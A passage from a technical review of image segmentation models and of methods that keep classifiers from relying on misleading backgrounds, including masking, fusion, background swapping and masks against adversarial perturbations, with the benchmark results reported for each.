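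A second model can also check the masks. Carion and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Meta's language model, to judge whether a phrase applies to an image and whether a mask is acceptable. These checks raised the score on SA-Co/Gold from 54.0 to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap to human annotators. Most of the gain came from checking whether the phrase applies. The extra model takes time on every image, so it makes most sense where a wrong mask would have serious consequences.

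Meta released the successor, SAM 3.1, in March 2026. It processes up to 16 tracked objects together instead of one at a time. With 128 objects, the paper by Carion and colleagues reports a speed-up of 5.2 times, while Meta's model card gives about 7 times. Accuracy rose on some video benchmarks and fell slightly on others. SAM 3.1 also has a newly trained detector, but swapping it in changed the reported video scores by less than a point, so masks for single photographs are unlikely to be much better.

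### Failures without an attacker

Benchmark averages are a poor guide to mask quality for a particular camera and object. Thin parts may be lost because the mask grids described above are coarser than the image. Losing a leg or an antenna barely affects IoU, because it contains few pixels, but it can remove the detail that distinguishes two species.

GrabCut fails on camouflaged objects because their colours match the background. Learned segmenters can also use texture and shape, but they have related gaps. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) show a room in which SAM 3 returns masks for "sofa" and "mirror" but none for "shadow". They trained an extension for concepts such as shadows, transparent objects and camouflaged objects, which leaves SAM 3's own outputs unchanged. On all seven of their tasks, the extension scored highest among the promptable models they compared,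 but its mask for "shadow" in the example room also covers the dark sofa.

On the crowded scenes in SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 came closer to human annotators than on the benchmark as a whole, scoring 60.3 against their 70.4. When an image produces several masks, the pipeline still needs a rule for handling them. It can classify each object separately, merge the masks, or keep only the largest, which may cover the wrong object.

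Unfamiliar concepts are harder for SAM 3. On the part of the benchmark whose phrases come from a broad list of encyclopedia concepts, it scored 42.9, while human annotators scored 71.6. Carion and colleagues list aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images among its weaknesses, and Meta gives "platelet" as an example. On RF-100VL, a collection of specialised detection tasks, SAM 3's average precision was 15.2 without further training and 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples.

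The phrase is often the problem in these cases. Carion and colleagues note that applying a new concept is harder than outlining an object already marked by a click or box. A segmenter that finds nothing for "platelet" may still outline a platelet if given a box around it. An example can also help with familiar objects. On COCO images that contained the requested object, adding one example box to the phrase raised average precision from 58.8 to 78.1.

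In a 2024 study, Wang, Zhao and Petzold found that the original SAM was generally less accurate on perturbed images, by an amount that depended on the type of perturbation. SAM 3's box detection score changes little with image style. It was 55.7 on COCO-O, which includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, and 56.4 on ordinary COCO photographs. Much of this robustness comes from the encoder. In shorter training runs, the detector scored 42.5 on COCO-O with its present encoder and 22.0 with Hiera, the type that SAM 2 uses. But a good score on cartoons doesn't ensure good masks from a camera on a moving vehicle, because motion blur and fog remove the sharp edges that a clean drawing has.

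### Variation in the box

When the prompt is a box, its position is another source of error. Developers usually train and test segmenters with the tight box computed from the true mask, perhaps with slight random shifts. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) studied how segmenters perform with boxes that people draw.

The study used 50 objects from each of ten datasets, seven of everyday images and three of medical images, and recruited 2,500 people online. Each participant saw an image with the target object outlined for three seconds, then the object alone on a grey background for another three. The full image then returned without the outline, and the participant drew one box around the object. Half the participants used phones. The study collected 25,000 boxes, 50 for each of the 500 objects.

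Moskalenko and colleagues then gave these boxes to 15 models, including versions of SAM and SAM 2.1 but not SAM 3. On the COCO objects, the large version of SAM 2.1 reached a mean IoU of 85.5%, but scores for the same object varied between users, with an average standard deviation of 13.1 points. Some of this variation may come from people misremembering the target, but careless drawing explains less of it than one would expect, because box accuracy correlated only weakly with mask quality on most datasets.

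To see why, the researchers tried about a million boxes on some objects, keeping the centre fixed and varying the height and width. Large ranges of heights and widths gave good masks but contained isolated "holes", where changing the box by a single pixel produced a much worse mask.

A search of this kind is too slow for thousands of images, so the researchers used gradients to look for bad boxes. The search keeps the image and the model fixed and adjusts only the box's four coordinates. It starts from the tight box and takes 50 steps towards a worse mask. Without a constraint, it would move the box off the object, so they measured how far the participants' boxes deviated from the tight ones, fitted a probability distribution to these deviations and penalised boxes that people would be unlikely to draw. Running the search in the opposite direction finds unusually good boxes.

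These are the mean IoUs, in percent, for the largest version of each model. SAM-HQ is a variant of SAM built for finer outlines, and ADE20K is a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Model | COCO, tight box | COCO, worst box found | ADE20K, tight box | ADE20K, worst box found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 87.5 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 49.2 |
| SAM-HQ | 87.7 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 40.7 |
| SAM 2.1 | 87.8 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 23.4 |

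The three models score almost the same on COCO with tight boxes, but with the worst boxes SAM 2.1 falls about 15 points behind its predecessor, so a newer model isn't necessarily more stable. Moskalenko and colleagues found that the worst boxes reduced IoU by 30% on average across their experiments. The best boxes improved on the tight ones by only about 3%.

The search needs the true mask and the model's gradients, so its results show how bad a plausible box can be, but not how often such a box will occur. The participants' boxes are better evidence of frequency, but only for systems in which people draw the boxes. A detector makes different errors, so a builder who uses one should test the segmenter with that detector's boxes. The holes are also a reason to check masks during operation, by shifting the box a few pixels in several directions and comparing the resulting masks. This takes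 little extra computation because SAM's image encoder, the most computationally demanding part, doesn't depend on the prompt and needs to run only once per image. If the masks differ greatly, the system can treat the result as unreliable.

*BREPS* also gives reason to test specialised models on the images in question rather than rely on their names. RobustSAM, a variant designed for degraded images, scored between 34.2% and 77.7% on COCO with tight boxes, depending on its size, while all versions of the ordinary SAM scored about 87%. Differences in how the researchers ran the models might explain part of this large gap. On heart scans with participants' boxes, MedSAM, a medical variant, scored 40.3% and the largest ordinary SAM scored 83.1%, but the two were nearly equal on breast ultrasound images.

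### Different errors with the same IoU

Such a test needs a better measure than IoU alone. Let u be the number of missed object pixels and v the number of retained background pixels, both divided by the area of the object. Then

IoU = (1 − u) / (1 + v)

Take an object of 100 by 100 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. If the mask is 5 pixels too wide on every side, it measures 110 by 110 and covers 12,100 pixels. Its IoU is 10,000/12,100, or 0.83. Two quite different masks have the same score:

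| Mask | IoU | Missed object pixels | Retained background pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels too wide on every side | 0.83 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 17 pixels short at one end | 0.83 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Exact outline plus a separate block of 45 by 45 pixels | 0.83 | 0 | 2,025 |

The wide mask keeps the whole object and removes about 95% of the 40,176 background pixels. The remaining border may show that the object is standing on sand, but little else about the scene. If the object is a gull, the short mask might remove the bill, which may be the feature that distinguishes the gull from a similar species, and no classifier can recover that detail from the edited image. The separate block is harmless if it contains plain sand, but it is large enough to let through a complete adversarial sticker.

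IoU also depends on the object's size. A mask that extends 5 pixels too far on every side gives an IoU of 0.95 for an object of 400 by 400 pixels and 0.44 for one of 20 by 20. A low score on a distant animal may therefore come from an error of only a few pixels, and the mask of a close animal can score high even if it misses an ear.

Averaging IoU across photographs can also hide complete failures. A segmenter that scores 0.9 on 95 photographs and misses the object completely on the other five has a mean of 0.855. A segmenter that scores 0.855 on all 100 has the same mean but may never miss an object.

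### Accepting a segmenter

The test photographs should come from the camera that the system will use. A random sample may contain too few difficult cases, so the builder should draw a separate sample for each important background and condition, such as beach, dusk or rain, and add photographs without the object. If 300 photographs show no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

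Annotators should outline the objects without seeing the segmenter's masks, because otherwise they may accept its errors. Some published benchmarks don't meet this condition. Carion and colleagues state that parts of their benchmark use masks that SAM 2 generated from boxes. A high score on those images partly measures agreement with SAM 2. Annotators also need rules for doubtful cases, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. A second person should independently outline some of the objects, because a segmenter can't be expected to match the reference more closely than two careful people match each other. Annotators should separately mark any part that is essential for recognizing the object.

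**The builder should measure a mask's two errors separately.** Missed foreground is the share of the object's pixels that the mask leaves out, and retained background is the share of background pixels that it keeps. For protection against stickers, the size of the largest connected piece of retained background is also worth recording. To set limits on these errors, the builder can gradually shrink and widen the hand-drawn masks and note where the classifier's accuracy begins to fall. The builder should adjust thresholds and prompts on photographs that are not in the final test.

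Suppose a segmenter for cows gives these **invented** results:

| Measure (invented numbers) | Grass, 150 photographs | Beach, 150 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU of non-empty masks | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mean missed foreground of non-empty masks | 3% | 7% |
| Mean retained background of non-empty masks | 2% | 1% |
| Non-empty masks without the head | 1 | 14 |
| Empty masks | 1 | 12 |

The IoUs are almost equal, and the beach photographs retain less background. But the mask removes the head or the entire cow in 26 of the 150 beach photographs (17%), compared with two of the grass photographs. If the builder added the mask because the classifier fails on beaches, this segmenter isn't acceptable yet. Example boxes or fine-tuning on beach photographs would be sensible next steps.

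**The pipeline needs a rule for empty masks.** An empty mask can mean that the photograph contains no cow or that the segmenter has missed one. If the pipeline blanks everything, the classifier receives a black image and still returns a label. Passing on the original photograph avoids that, but it restores the background in the cases where the segmenter had difficulty. It also lets an attacker bypass the mask by making the segmenter miss the cow. This is a realistic concern, since Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* that a single perturbation pushed the average mIoU of SAM 3 and related models below 5% with phrase prompts.

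Where an attack is plausible or a wrong label could do harm, the pipeline should return "no decision" and send the photograph to a person. In the invented test, it would send 12 of the 150 beach photographs. A harmless application, such as sorting holiday pictures, can use the whole photograph instead, as long as it records that it did so. The pipeline should treat masks below a minimum area the same way, because a mask of three stray pixels is no more useful to the classifier than an empty one.

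## Using masks against misleading backgrounds

A builder with a dependable localiser can use its masks at prediction time or only during training. At prediction time, the pipeline can mask every photograph so that the classifier receives the cow without the beach. This works even with a classifier that cannot be retrained, but every mask error reaches the classifier. During training, the builder can use the masks to paste cows onto many different scenes, then deploy an ordinary classifier that takes in the whole photograph. This keeps the localiser out of the deployed system but requires a new training run.

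### What the fill leaves behind

Every way of removing the background at prediction time lets some information through.

| Treatment | What still reaches the classifier | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the box | Background in the corners of the box | Resizing the crop hides how large the object was in the frame |
| Fill with one colour | The object's outline, size and position | A large flat area, which is rare in ordinary photographs |
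| Blur | The background's colours and rough layout | The object's colours can bleed into the background |
| Inpaint or paste in a new scene | The outline, if the seam is visible | The new scene can mislead too |

An object's outline carries a lot of information. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained classifiers on photographs with the object cut out, leaving a hole in its shape. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds in which the background plays no obvious role, the classifier still named the right breed 51.3% of the time, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Much of that score probably comes from the shape of the hole.

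A correct outline is legitimate evidence about the object, but a mask whose errors depend on the scene also carries information about the background. If a segmenter trims the legs off every animal that stands in long grass, a legless outline indicates grass, and a classifier trained on such masks can learn to use that cue.

The background left in the corners of a box may matter little. The same researchers tested boxes and masks on Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of four dog breeds in which the backgrounds change between training and test. A ResNet-50 trained on full images scored 71.4%. Training and testing on cropped boxes raised this to 95.0%, and blanking the background pixels inside the crop added only 0.6 points. A detector may be enough for compact objects such as dogs.

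The fill colour matters most when the classifier has never trained on blanked images. Classifiers usually subtract the average colour of their training data from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. For ImageNet, the average red value is about 124 and the standard deviation about 58, so a black pixel enters the network as −124/58, or about −2.1, while a pixel of the average colour enters as zero. Filling with the average colour is therefore milder than filling with black, although neither looks like a normal scene. Retraining the classifier on filled images is a more thorough remedy than changing the fill colour.

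Blurring removes texture, but blurred grass is still green. A careless implementation also blurs the whole photograph before pasting the sharp cow back, which leaves a brown halo around it. To avoid the halo, the code can average background pixels only:

b = G(x⊙(1−m)) / G(1−m)

Here G is the blur, and the division corrects for the missing cow pixels. Deep inside a large object, the blur may not reach any background pixels, but the object covers that area anyway.

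Inpainting a new background gives the most natural image but is the slowest option. It can also bring back the misleading background, because a generative model that fills in the surroundings of a cow may well produce a pasture. At prediction time, a crop with a plain fill is the sensible starting point.

### Masked classification without retraining

Rubinstein and colleagues built a complete classifier of this kind from existing models. They call it OCCAM, short for Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks. It works in four steps:

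1. A segmenter called HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation) divides the photograph into masks, without class names or prompts.
2. A filter discards masks that cover less than 0.1% of the image or consist of more than 30 separate pieces. It also discards any mask that covers at least six of eight key points (the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides), since such a mask is probably background.
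3. For each remaining mask, the code turns everything else grey, crops a square around the object and resizes it.
4. CLIP classifies the cut-outs, and a "foreground score" determines which cut-out supplies the final answer.

The foreground score is the difficult part, because the segmenter doesn't indicate which of its masks is the target. For their headline results, Rubinstein and colleagues relied on the true label and chose the cut-out that gave it the highest probability. Their deployable alternative uses entropy, which measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

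H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while equal probabilities give 1.10. Low entropy suggests that the cut-out contains something the classifier recognises. The score averages the entropy over five CLIP models trained on different datasets, so one overconfident model has less influence.

These are the results for a large CLIP model:

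| Benchmark | No mask | Mask chosen by entropy | Mask chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| CounterAnimal, drop from usual to unusual scenes | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

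UrbanCars pastes city and country cars onto matching or conflicting scenes, along with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. ImageNet-D uses a generative model to put objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The deployable version helps a great deal on ImageNet-D, but on ImageNet-9 it does worse than leaving the background in.

Accuracy is limited more by how the mask is chosen than by the quality of the masks. On Waterbirds, human-made masks reached 96.7%, barely more than HQES masks chosen with the true label. Choosing the cut-out with the highest single probability gave 78.6%, five points lower than using no mask. A classifier could confidently label a cut-out of ocean "albatross", and this rule would then select it over the cut-out of the bird.

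The builder can often avoid this selection problem. If every photograph should contain a bird and the question is which kind, the prompt "bird" finds the target without presupposing the answer. Janouskova and colleagues used the prompts "dog" and "mushroom" this way in 2024. The method doesn't work for a general classifier with a thousand unrelated classes.

Removing a seriously misleading background works better than keeping all the pixels and marking where the model should focus. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested the second approach, using AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP that receives the mask as a fourth channel next to red, green and blue. With masks chosen by the true label, AlphaCLIP scored 89.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 96.0% for ordinary CLIP with grey fill and cropping. On ImageNet-D, AlphaCLIP scored 53.9% and ordinary CLIP with grey fill and cropping scored 68.0%.

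The entropy rule takes a lot of computation. For a photograph with ten candidate masks, it runs the segmenter once and the classifier 50 times, while the unmasked pipeline runs the classifier once.

### Combining the object with its context

Some backgrounds can help identify an object. Many fungi, for example, grow only in certain surroundings. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) report that a classifier's accuracy on FungiTastic, a large collection of mushroom photographs, fell from 47.6% on full photographs to 45.0% on cropped mushrooms, even after fine-tuning on the crops. They propose classifying both the object and the full photograph, then choosing between the answers.

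Their method, RCOR, uses the detector OWLv2 to propose boxes without class names. Each box k comes with an objectness score wₖ, which is high when the box seems to contain a complete object of any kind. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring box and every other box that scores above 0.2. A classifier then labels each crop with confidence pₖ and the full photograph with confidence p_full. The winning crop is the one with the largest product wₖ·pₖ. Writing w\* and p\* for its two scores, and w₁ for the highest objectness score in the photograph, the fusion rule is:

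- if w\*·p\* > w₁·p_full, return the label of the winning crop;
- otherwise, return the label of the full photograph.

Suppose a beach photograph contains a parasol with an objectness of 0.7 and a cow with 0.6. The classifier labels the parasol with a confidence of 0.5 and the cow with 0.8, so the cow has the higher product, 0.48 against 0.35. If the classifier labels the full photograph "seashore" with a confidence of 0.6, the product is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the pipeline returns "cow". At a confidence of 0.75, the product rises to 0.53, and the pipeline returns "seashore". The rule has no trained parameters and is easy to inspect, but it protects against a misleading background only when the classifier's confidence on the full photograph is low enough.

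Janouskova and colleagues tested it with a small supervised network, ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, and with SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. Neither had any training on crops for these results:

| Test set | ConvNeXt: full / object / fused | SigLIP 2: full / object / fused |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 |
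| CounterAnimal, unusual scenes | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |

Hard ImageNet has 15 classes in which object and background are strongly linked. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual rooms, positions and views. Classifying the object alone works badly on Hard ImageNet, largely because the detector misses the right object. Fusion recovers nearly all of that loss and keeps most of the gains elsewhere.

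A fixed crop of the centre of the photograph, which needs no detector, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5% on ObjectNet and 76.7% on the unusual CounterAnimal scenes. That accounts for most of the improvement on both, presumably because people tend to put the object in the middle and a crop enlarges it. On ImageNet-A the centre crop reached only 13.8%, so finding the object does matter there.

The other control is to combine two classifiers that both use the full photograph, since averaging out errors can help by itself. In the 2024 paper, Janouskova and colleagues found that such a pair scored 48.5% on FungiTastic, while the object and the full photograph together scored 48.3%. On a set of Hard ImageNet classes in rare surroundings, however, the object helped: 88.8% against 82.9% for the pair. (They located the objects in this test by prompting the detector with the true label.)

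On Spawrious, comparing confidences scored lower than using the object alone, because the full-photograph classifier was often confidently wrong. In the 2025 experiments, ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on full photographs, 94.3% on the object and 83.0% after fusion. The 2024 paper includes a more cautious rule, which accepts the object's label if its confidence exceeds a threshold t and otherwise compares the two confidences. With that rule, fusion scored 91.3% on Spawrious, the same as the object alone, but it gained less on ordinary photographs.

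The builder can't choose between these rules using photographs that share the training set's bias, because relying on the background doesn't lower accuracy on them. When Janouskova and colleagues selected the fusion method on validation images with the usual backgrounds, accuracy on the Spawrious test set was 43.0%, no better than without the object. Even a small set of photographs with unusual backgrounds would have revealed the problem.

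The gains also depend on the classifier. For EVA-02, a much larger supervised model, fusion lowered ImageNet accuracy from 90.1% to 89.3%, though it still helped on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Prompting the detector with the true label raised the fused score to 90.3%, which suggests that localisation is the bottleneck. In 2024, fusion reportedly doubled the accuracy of the biology model BioCLIP on FungiTastic from 19% to 38%, but the 2025 paper, which uses a different fusion rule, reports only a slight improvement for the same model.

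Context can come from metadata instead of pixels. FungiTastic records each mushroom's habitat, and adding that record to the object-only classifier raised its accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. Where such records exist, the pipeline can discard the background and still use the information it would have supplied.

### Using masks only in training

The correct label is known during training, so a builder can prompt a segmenter with "cow" for every photograph of a cow. This wouldn't work at prediction time, when the label is what the system has to predict. During training, the segmenter can also run slowly and offline, and a person can discard bad masks.

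Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two extra versions of each training image. A factual image keeps the object and replaces its surroundings. A counterfactual image keeps the surroundings and fills in the place where the object was. Training then rewards the classifier for giving the true label on the original and factual images, and penalises it for giving that label on the counterfactual image. One way to write the total loss is:

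L = −log p(y | x) − λ₁ log p(y | x_factual) − λ₂ log(1 − p(y | x_counterfactual))

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added terms. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "cow" for an empty pasture, the last term is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 before weighting. If the probability is 0.1, the term falls to −log 0.9, or about 0.1.

The method needs a box or mask for every training image, and the builder has to balance the weights. With only two classes, lowering the probability of "waterbird" on an empty lake raises that of "landbird", so the last term could also teach the classifier to associate lakes with landbirds.

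Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, avoid both the extra loss terms and the masks for every image. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works as follows on Waterbirds, where most training images show a bird against its expected background:

1. **Label a few images coarsely.** One person divided each of 287 images into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and marked the cells that contained part of the bird. This took slightly more than four hours, or a little under a minute per image.
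2. **Train a patch-wise detector.** A small network learns to predict the probability that each cell contains foreground. It then processes the whole training set.
3. **Cut out two masks.** A high threshold selects the cells that are almost certainly bird. A lower threshold finds every cell that might contain some bird, so that the code can remove all of them from the background. With invented thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2, a cell with a probability of 0.5 would end up in neither the bird nor the background.
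4. **Fill the hole.** An inpainting network called AOT-GAN completes the background where the bird was.
5. **Recombine.** For every training example, the code picks a bird, rotates, resizes and shifts it, and pastes it onto a random background. It draws half of the backgrounds from waterbird images and half from landbird images, so the scene no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to label the backgrounds.
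6. **Train an ordinary classifier** on these composites with the usual loss.

The two thresholds differ because one error does more harm than the other. Any water left attached to a waterbird is copied with it into every composite and still predicts the label, while a badly filled patch in a background appears behind both kinds of bird and so doesn't help predict the label. This is probably why the filling method mattered so little. AOT-GAN beat scrambled pixels or the image's average colour by only about two points of worst-group accuracy, and constant grey and random noise did worst.

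Labelling errors matter more. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when Roder and Schweighofer marked every cell that contained even one bird pixel, but it dropped sharply when they marked only cells entirely inside the bird. Annotators should therefore include cells they are unsure about. Coarser grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 cells also caused large drops in accuracy.

The most demanding test removes all landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the training data. These are the resulting accuracies for ResNet-50, along with those of three general models that received no training on Waterbirds:

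| Method | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| DFR | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| SAM 3, untrained on the task | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| CLIP, untrained on the task | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, untrained on the task | 70.6% | 86.5% |

DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) retrains a network's last layer on data in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, so it can't work as intended if two combinations are missing. With the 240 images of the rare combinations restored, DFR reached 90.7% on the worst group, close to AutoBackSwap's 93.0%. The case for background swapping is therefore strongest when the builder has no counterexamples, since even a few hundred make much simpler methods competitive.

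AutoBackSwap beat Chang and colleagues' method by 13.1 points, which is a large lead, especially since their method had human-made masks for all the images. But Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because the test images are pasted composites, much like the ones AutoBackSwap makes for training. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned every method on the version with the rare combinations, which a builder without photographs of those combinations couldn't do.

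The two methods' results were much closer on Spawrious. AutoBackSwap had the higher worst-group accuracy in four of the six settings, and Chang and colleagues' method had the higher accuracy in the other two, including the hardest (66.7% against 64.3%). Spawrious images come from a generative model, as do the vehicle images in the study's third dataset. None of the three datasets consists of unedited photographs.

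The general models' low scores also need careful interpretation. Roder and Schweighofer made SAM 3 classify, which it wasn't designed to do, by prompting it with each class name and taking the class whose mask covered the largest area. CLIP's low score is probably due largely to the class names. Rubinstein and colleagues gave a different CLIP model the names of individual bird species, then grouped its answers into the two classes, and it reached 83.6% on the worst group without any mask. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, did best of the three here, but only when instructed to ignore the background. On the hardest Spawrious setting, CLIP scored 79.9%, well ahead of both trained methods, so trying a general model first can save the builder the trouble of training one.

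Training on random backgrounds doesn't teach a classifier to use helpful context. The composites can also look implausible, with birds at the wrong scale or floating in mid-air. And swapping backgrounds doesn't remove misleading cues on the object itself, such as an ear tag that appears only on the cows of one farm.

### Editing what a robot's camera shows

A robot policy has a similar problem with irrelevant objects, but it can't discard the whole background. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) studies models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. In experiments with a physical robot, distracting objects and backgrounds lowered success rates by up to 40%.

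BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA) leaves the model unchanged and edits the image while the robot is running. It finds regions that are irrelevant to the task and checks which of them the model is sensitive to. Automated image-editing tools then alter only those regions, as little as possible. If the instruction is to put a carrot on a plate, a toy next to the plate might be edited, while a plain wall that doesn't affect the robot's movements would stay as it is. With these edits, the models performed nearly as well as they did without distractions.

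The sensitivity check is also useful for classifiers, because it limits the unfamiliar pixels that filling introduces. For a robot, though, a wrong edit could have physical consequences. A cup that is irrelevant to the instruction may still be in the arm's path, and a policy can't steer around an object that the editor has erased. The system needs a separate source of information about obstacles, such as a depth sensor whose data the editor doesn't change.

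### Choosing a design

The designs differ in what they need before deployment and in what they run for each photograph:

| Design | Labels needed | Work per photograph | Useful context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at prediction time | None, or one category name | Segmenter, plus a classifier run for each candidate object | Lost |
| Fuse object and full photograph | A few photographs with unusual backgrounds, to choose the rule | Detector, plus a classifier run for each crop and one for the full photograph | Kept |
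| Swap backgrounds in training | A few hundred coarse masks, or a segmenter run offline | One classifier run | Mostly lost |
| Factual and counterfactual training | A mask or box for every training image | One classifier run | Mostly lost |

If the builder can retrain the classifier and the background is more often misleading than helpful, swapping backgrounds in training is the best default. It adds no computation at prediction time, whereas running SAM 3 on millions of photographs takes a lot. Roder and Schweighofer put SAM 3 at about 30 times the size of their specialised models. For common objects, SAM 3 can still supply the training masks. Prompted with "dog", it failed on fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious images. Hand-labelled cells make more sense for unusual subjects such as machine parts or tissue samples.

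If retraining isn't possible, the localiser has to run at prediction time. Prompting it with a single category is better than choosing among many masks by confidence. A centre crop is worth trying before adding a localiser, because it takes almost no compute and may give much of the benefit.

Fusion is the better choice when the surroundings often help, as with fungi, provided that the builder has photographs with unusual backgrounds to test the rule on. If a confident mistake caused by the background would be serious, the threshold rule is safer than simply comparing confidences.

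The choice of method changes if an attacker can alter the background. A classifier trained on swapped backgrounds still takes in every background pixel, so the attacker can still affect its output directly. Fusion has the same weakness because it also uses the full photograph. Only masking at prediction time removes the background pixels, and then the localiser itself has to withstand the attack.

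## Removing the background to resist adversarial perturbations

In a photograph of a cow on a beach, an attacker can spread many small changes over both the cow and the sand. If the pipeline then blacks out the sand, only the changes to the cow reach the classifier. How much this helps depends on how much of the attacker's influence comes from the background and on whether the mask stays accurate under attack.

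### Attacking only the background

*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, while trying to leave the object in each photograph untouched. A small network proposed a box around the object. PGD then raised the classifier's loss by making small changes only to pixels outside the box, so the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

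The attack was tested on nine photographs. Inception's mean confidence in the right class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the right class dropped out of its top ten predictions every time. Inception had already misclassified one of the nine, a kite, as an umbrella, so only eight of the photographs are informative. The attack altered 49% of the pixels on average, but on a photograph of a hammer, altering just 15.5% cut the confidence from 0.93 to 0.0004.

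Nine photographs are too few to measure how often such an attack succeeds. Some boxes also missed a little of the object, so a few of the altered pixels belonged to the foreground. Larger tests on small images gave mixed results. Rothberg and colleagues perturbed everything except the middle of each image. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels.

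A correct mask that the attacker can't influence would remove every change to the background, leaving only those that happened to fall on the object. It is harder to defend against an attacker who deliberately perturbs the object as well.

### Masks out of the attacker's reach

*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Vaishnavi, Cong et al., 2019) tests whether removing the background makes an image classifier harder to attack. The idea came from MNIST, where turning every pixel pure black or pure white makes a classifier much harder to attack, though doing the same to photographs helps little. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspected that this works on digits because it resets the black background, erasing most of the attacker's changes. If so, blanking the background of a photograph should help too.

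Vaishnavi and colleagues built two datasets to test this. For the first, they cropped objects of ten classes from COCO, resized the crops to 32 by 32 pixels and used COCO's own annotations as masks. The objects fill about 56% of these crops. The second dataset consists of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They made its masks with a custom segmenter that, like GrabCut, is based on graph cuts. The segmenter relied on the sign being near the centre and contrasting with its surroundings. It kept only about 25% of the pixels, a low share that they attributed to the segmenter's imperfections.

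They then trained VGG-19 classifiers on unmasked or masked images, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Training | Images | COCO, no attack | COCO, PGD | Signs, no attack | Signs, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmasked | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Ordinary | Masked | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
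| Adversarial | Unmasked | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | Masked | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

With ordinary training, masking was almost useless on COCO. The attack still defeated the classifier on about 96% of the images that it would otherwise have got right. With adversarial training, masking raised accuracy under attack by 22.8 points. Part of that gain comes from better accuracy in general, since masking also added 11.4 points without an attack. But the unmasked classifier kept only half of its normal accuracy under attack, while the masked one kept 74%, so masking did improve robustness as well. For the traffic signs, the gains were 19.7 points with ordinary training and 9.3 with adversarial training. (The paper's conclusion gives gains of 21.8 and 1.7 points for the two adversarially trained pairs, which doesn't match its own table.)

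These figures are best cases, because on both datasets the attacker couldn't alter the masks and PGD could change only foreground pixels. Vaishnavi and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on what masks can contribute. The PGD attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might lower all the PGD figures. The unmasked COCO images were already crops, so the COCO experiment compares masks with boxes, not with full photographs.

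The comparison also changes two things at once, because the masked classifiers trained on different images and faced an attacker with fewer pixels to change. Restricting the attack on the unmasked classifier to foreground pixels would help separate the two effects.

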